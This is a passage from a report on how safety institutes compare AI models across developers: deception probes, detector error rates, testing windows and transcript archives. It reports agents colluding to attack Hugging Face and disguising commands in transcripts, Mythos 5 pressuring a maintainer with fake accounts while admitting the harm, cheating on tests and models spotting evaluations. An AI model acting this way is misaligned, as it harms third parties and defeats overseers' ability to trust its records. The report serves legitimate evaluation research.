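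*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) compares probes for harmful replies in models from the Mistral, Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma-4 families. Each probe measures a particular direction in a model's activations, and each scored about 0.97 or higher on data like its training data. The directions had almost nothing in common across models. Every pair had a cosine similarity within 0.02 of zero, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones.

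This is about as much agreement as chance would produce, since two random directions among 4,096 numbers typically have a similarity of about 0.016, positive or negative. An institute therefore cannot simply copy a probe from one company's model to another's. The models may still represent harmful content in the same way, because two models that carry out the same computation with their internal numbers in a different order would have probes that look unrelated.

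Probes can also lose accuracy between versions of one model. In the same paper, probes built for the finished Mistral and Llama models scored only about 0.72 and 0.70 when applied to the versions from before training on human feedback. An institute that tests several checkpoints from one developer may need to rebuild, or at least recheck, its probe for each one.

### Detectors that transfer between models

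One way around the problem is for the institute to run the same set of reference prompts, or anchors, through every model. It can then describe each new reply by how closely the model's activations resemble its activations for each anchor. The raw numbers differ between models, but a description such as "very similar to anchor 3 and unlike anchor 8" can mean much the same thing in all of them.

*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) used this approach to train a lie detector on one family of models and apply it to two others without further training. The average AUROC was 0.933, but it fell to 0.821 when the method of prompting the models to lie also changed. These results are promising, but they come from one author's experiments on small models, mostly with lies the models were instructed to tell. Goyal and colleagues' probes failed on some new kinds of lie even within a single model, so a detector that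 works across companies would need testing on many kinds of lie before an institute could rely on it.

Another option is a measure that does not depend on how a model arranges its numbers. Nyoma uses residual rank, the share of a model's internal activity that lies outside its eight strongest patterns:

*residual rank = 1 − (strength of the eight strongest patterns ÷ strength of all patterns)*

The idea is that a model that knows the truth while stating a falsehood has more going on internally. In three models that he instructed to lie, every lie had a higher residual rank than the model's honest answer to the same question. The averages were:

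| Model | Honest answers | Honest mistakes | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.160 | Not in this comparison | 0.227 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.198 | 0.227 | 0.279 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.117 | 0.198 | 0.300 |

A single cut-off would not work for all three models, because the average lie by the smaller Qwen model has the same residual rank as the average honest mistake by the larger one. Comparing lies with honest answers within each model avoids this problem, just as the FDA compared drug and placebo patients within each trial before combining trials. But this comparison requires an honest answer to the same question, which an institute can arrange in a test but will not have for an ordinary conversation.

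Output probabilities may be easier to pool than activations, because a probability of 20 percent means the same thing in every model, even though models divide text into different pieces. In Goyal and colleagues' tests on one new kind of lie, probes that used only output probabilities did better than probes that also used the model's hidden layers. They did not test whether a probe for one company's model works on another's, so this only suggests that pooling output probabilities is worth trying.

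### Pooling verdicts with different error rates

Until such methods mature, an institute can use whatever probe works best for each model and pool the results, such as the share of replies that each probe flags as lies. Sharing these numbers reveals less about a company's model than sharing activations would, but developers may still restrict what is shared. Under OpenAI's published sample terms for private testers, the outputs of unreleased models are confidential and testers need OpenAI's approval before publication.

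Verdicts from unequal detectors can be badly misleading. Suppose two developers' models both lie in 5 percent of replies. One developer grants access to internals and the other only to text:

| | Developer A (internals) | Developer B (text only) |
|---|---|---|
| True share of lies | 5% | 5% |
| Lies the detector catches | 95% | 60% |
| Honest replies it flags by mistake | 1% | 10% |
| Replies it flags | 5.7% | 12.5% |

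The developer that gave less access looks more than twice as dishonest. If the institute knows each detector's error rates, it can correct for them:

*estimated share of lies = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (share of lies caught − false alarm rate)*

This gives 5 percent for both models. The estimate for developer B is less precise, and the institute would need about seven times as many replies from B's model to match the precision for A's. That is often affordable through an API. The institute can therefore use extra queries instead of access to internals to estimate how often a model lies, but not to determine whether a particular reply is a lie.

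The correction works only if the error rates are accurate. An institute can measure them by telling each model to lie and counting how many lies its detector catches, but the rates may be very different for lies a model tells without being instructed to. If developer A's detector catches only 30 percent of those, it will flag about 2.5 percent of replies, and the formula will put the share of lies at 1.5 percent instead of the true 5 percent. Developer A's model would look far more honest than it is, even though the developer had given the institute deeper access.

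## Short testing periods and lasting records

A time limit reduces how much testing an institute can do on a model, which mainly weakens its assessment of that model. Once access ends, the institute also cannot run new tests on it to answer later questions. This does more harm to pooling, because comparisons over time need models that the institute may no longer be able to run.

### How long outside testers get

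The EU's code of practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most tests. Developers have usually allowed much less before a release. The blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected testing periods from testers' reports and from system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with their models. An AI model did most of the research for the list, and miclchen spot-checked it. Recent entries include:

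| Model | Release | Tester | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI and Apollo | Less than a week |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | Eight days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | CAISI | One week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | Three working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | CAISI | One week |
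| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | Eight days |

Many developers do not publish these periods, so the list may not be typical. Testing can also take up only part of the access period. CAISI's week with Opus 4.5 included at least two or three days of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The 30 days that Executive Order 14409 allows would roughly match the EU's 20 business days.

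Developers can give testers more time when no release date is near. In 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents.

### What testers cut first

According to Charnock and colleagues, testers given three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new tests, adapt old ones, build software suited to the model or repeat failed runs. They use public benchmarks and prompts they already have instead. Apollo received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, 12 days before the launch. It expected that the necessary experiments would take a long time to develop, and decided not to give a formal assessment.

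These cuts to testing time harm pooling less than the study of a single model. Comparisons across developers rely on standard tests, which an institute has ready before the model arrives. The institute can also run many copies of a test at once, so a few days may be enough for many runs.

Running copies in parallel does not shorten the cycle of running a test, reading the transcripts and fixing mistakes. If a run takes two days and the reading and fixing take one, an institute can complete one cycle in three working days and six in 20. In AISI's hacking tests of July 2026, a faulty prompt led agents in some runs to believe that the task had no legitimate solution. If a mistake like this affects the only cycle for one developer's model, that model will look worse than its rivals for reasons unrelated to the developer.

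Some behaviour takes longer to appear than any of these periods. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before it let staff use Claude Mythos Preview widely as an agent. The most concerning behaviour emerged only during later internal use, according to *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology. Anthropic had found it hard to test long runs on a network in a short time.

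Longer testing periods can also delay a release and take up the developer's staff time. Charnock and colleagues add that a model may change so much during 20 business days that the tested version differs from the released one. An institute that pools such results would partly be comparing versions that were never released.

### Six days at OpenAI

In late July and August 2026, OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Two worked for METR and one for Redwood Research, both AI safety groups. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice.

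The two sides agreed on seven questions:

- Which models took part?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did they do, and in what order?
- How did they reason about it?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- Did they work together?
- Did the benchmark contribute to their behaviour?

They left out whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training. Someone comparing developers would most want answers to those questions.

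The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, sent more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had since deactivated and encrypted. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use the model either. The investigators could read what the model had done, but they could not run tests to find out why. For example, many agents had received impossible tasks, and nobody could give the same agents a solvable version to see whether they would still cheat.

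The extra visits improved the evidence. At first the researchers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. A sample chosen that way is a poor guide to how many agents used the message board without attacking anyone. On the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the board, including some from the first set.

Three people could not read so much text in six days, so they relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. They found that the agents made many errors. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models involved in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled them.

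OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR says the report notes any removal that was important to its conclusions. According to Goyal and colleagues, this was the only external investigation, and the breach did not trigger compulsory reporting under California's SB 53, which defines critical safety incidents narrowly.

### Restarting a model from a saved transcript

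AISI could investigate Mythos 5's attempted supply-chain attack of July 2026 more deeply because it could still run the model. Mythos 5 had used fake accounts to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes new experiments that started from the transcript of that run.

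They summarized the model's work up to the moment before the attack, much as agents routinely do during long tasks. They then edited the summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and let the model continue in a simulation without internet access. In separate runs, they asked the model directly whether an attack would do harm.

After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that attacking would harm a real person and was outside the task. But it still attacked in every observed run, even after 16 edits. With both the edits and a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

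The team gave other models the same starting point, so a single transcript from one company's model became a test for models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues left out GPT-6 Astra because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

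### New questions for old transcripts

An institute that no longer has access to a model can still search its old transcripts, as AISI did when it looked for sandbagging. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a search of all 122 runs, across seven models, of the test in which Mythos 5 attempted the attack. Staff found 19 actions outside the permitted scope, in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Those runs were not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. AISI is also auditing earlier evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed.

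Keeping old transcripts also lets an institute change its scoring rules and rescore models it tested earlier without repeating the test. METR (2026) measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. Counting runs in which the model cheated as failures gave 11.3 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, beyond the range in which METR trusts the test, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*.

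UK AISI has released free software for such searches, which it explains in *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*. According to NIST, CAISI advised on the software's features. If both institutes ran the same search on their own archives, they could combine the counts without exchanging developers' confidential transcripts.

However, an archive can't make up for limits on the original access. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, measured how often models mentioned that they might be in a test. With reasoning switched on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3 percent of cases and a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 in 17.1 percent. GPT-5 never did, but AISI had no access to its reasoning, where such remarks would be most likely to appear. Nobody can therefore tell from those transcripts whether GPT-5 really differed.

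Transcripts can also be false. METR found that agents in the OpenAI incident had disguised commands in about 7 percent of the transcripts, so that these transcripts showed a different command from the one that ran. All the cases it found were small experiments. An institute can guard against this by keeping separate records, such as logs of network traffic. AISI discovered its own incident through unusual data transfers, before anyone had read the transcript.

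### Models that an institute can no longer run

Researchers can run a new trial of a drug decades after its approval because manufacturers can still make the same molecule. By contrast, a closed AI model runs only on computers its developer controls, and the developer can withdraw it at any time.

Preserving a retired model's weights makes later testing possible but does not give outsiders the right to test it. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, but it did not guarantee institutes continued access. OpenAI's encrypted research model is a more extreme case because even the company's own researchers could not access it.

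Charnock and colleagues argue that to repeat one another's tests, outsiders need stable access, meaning they can keep using a version after a newer one replaces it. Souly and colleagues ran into a mild form of this problem when they had to use the released Claude Opus 4.5 in one comparison because the preview version was unavailable. The two versions had given very similar results on related measures, so the substitution probably mattered little, but a larger difference between versions could have produced a false trend.

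An institute's agreement with the developer determines what it may keep from its tests. For the Mythos 5 investigation, AISI and Anthropic agreed that a few researchers at each organisation could analyse the full transcripts, while a larger group could see only redacted versions. An institute can keep and run an open-weight model indefinitely.

### Linking old tests to new ones

Institutes and developers also replace their tests, usually because the tests have become too easy for newer models. OpenAI dropped two tests of resistance to hidden instructions for this reason. It warns that readers should generally not compare scores from its earlier system cards with those for GPT-6 Astra, because its graders, data and policies change. Even the figures it reprints for older models may come from later versions of those models.

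After several such changes, most cells in an institute's table of results are empty. The invented example below covers six generations of models and five increasingly difficult tests. The scores are on an open-ended scale, like chess ratings, because percentages stop at 100.

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Test 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | – | – | – | – |
| B | 60 | 25 | – | – | – |
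| C | – | 55 | 30 | – | – |
| D | – | – | 70 | 30 | – |
| E | – | – | – | 60 | 40 |
| F | – | – | – | – | 65 |

Models A and F have no test in common, but models B to E each took an old test and a new one. Model B scored 35 points lower on test 2 than on test 1, so the institute estimates that test 2 is 35 points harder. By the same method, it estimates that tests 3, 4 and 5 are 25, 40 and 20 points harder than the tests before them. Adding these four differences to model F's score of 65 on test 5 gives the equivalent of 185 on test 1, which is 165 points more than model A.

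Each link adds error, because a model may happen to suit one test better than the other. If the errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of 3 points, the error from four links is:

*√(3² + 3² + 3² + 3²) = 6 points*

The 95 percent margin of error from linking is about 12 points either way. The institute can therefore be confident that models improved greatly between A and F, but an 8-point lead would not be enough to be confident that one company's new model is better than a rival's much older one. Comparing current models avoids this error because they took the same test and need no links.

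The total error can be larger if the errors are all in the same direction. Suppose the questions in each old test leak into the training data of the model that links it to the next test, raising that model's score on the old test by 3 points. Every new test will then look 3 points harder than it is, and the institute will overstate the progress from A to F by 12 points.

An institute can reduce independent errors by using more models for each link. With four linking models at each step, the error per link halves and the total falls to 3 points. Those models should come from several developers, because one company's models may share a strength or weakness on the new test.

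Gaps in access matter most when the missing model is the only one linking two tests. If model E had never reached the institute, no model would have taken both test 4 and test 5, and the institute could not have placed model F on the old scale. It could link the tests later if it could still run model D, or an open-weight model of similar ability, on test 5. A much older model such as B would help little, because it would fail almost every task in the new test. AISI reportedly had no access to Mythos 5.1 before its release, but the model appears in AISI's November study of the Mythos 5 incident. Some missing results can therefore be filled in later if the developer agrees.

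### How much old models matter

Models improve so fast that an institute might reasonably spend its limited time on the newest ones. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, writes that AISI reported the newer Mythos Preview's success in the simulated industrial attack only about a month after the first version's launch. A government preparing for such an attack has little use for a precise score from 2024. The public also can't use a closed model once its developer withdraws it, although old open-weight models remain in circulation.

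Old models are more useful for finding out whether safety has improved and why. In AISI's restarted runs, the newer Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack, unlike earlier Anthropic models. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that part of the improvement came from the model recognising more often that it might be in a test. If they had run only Opus 5.5, they would have seen only that it did not attack, but they could investigate why because they had put several generations of models in the same situation and had access to their reasoning.

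Explanations can also come late. A developer may disclose two years after a release that it had changed how it rewarded success in training. To check whether the change reduced cheating, an institute would want to run its current test on the models from before and after the change. If each major developer kept one or two models a year available to institutes on its own servers, institutes could run many such checks without developers having to keep every version in service.
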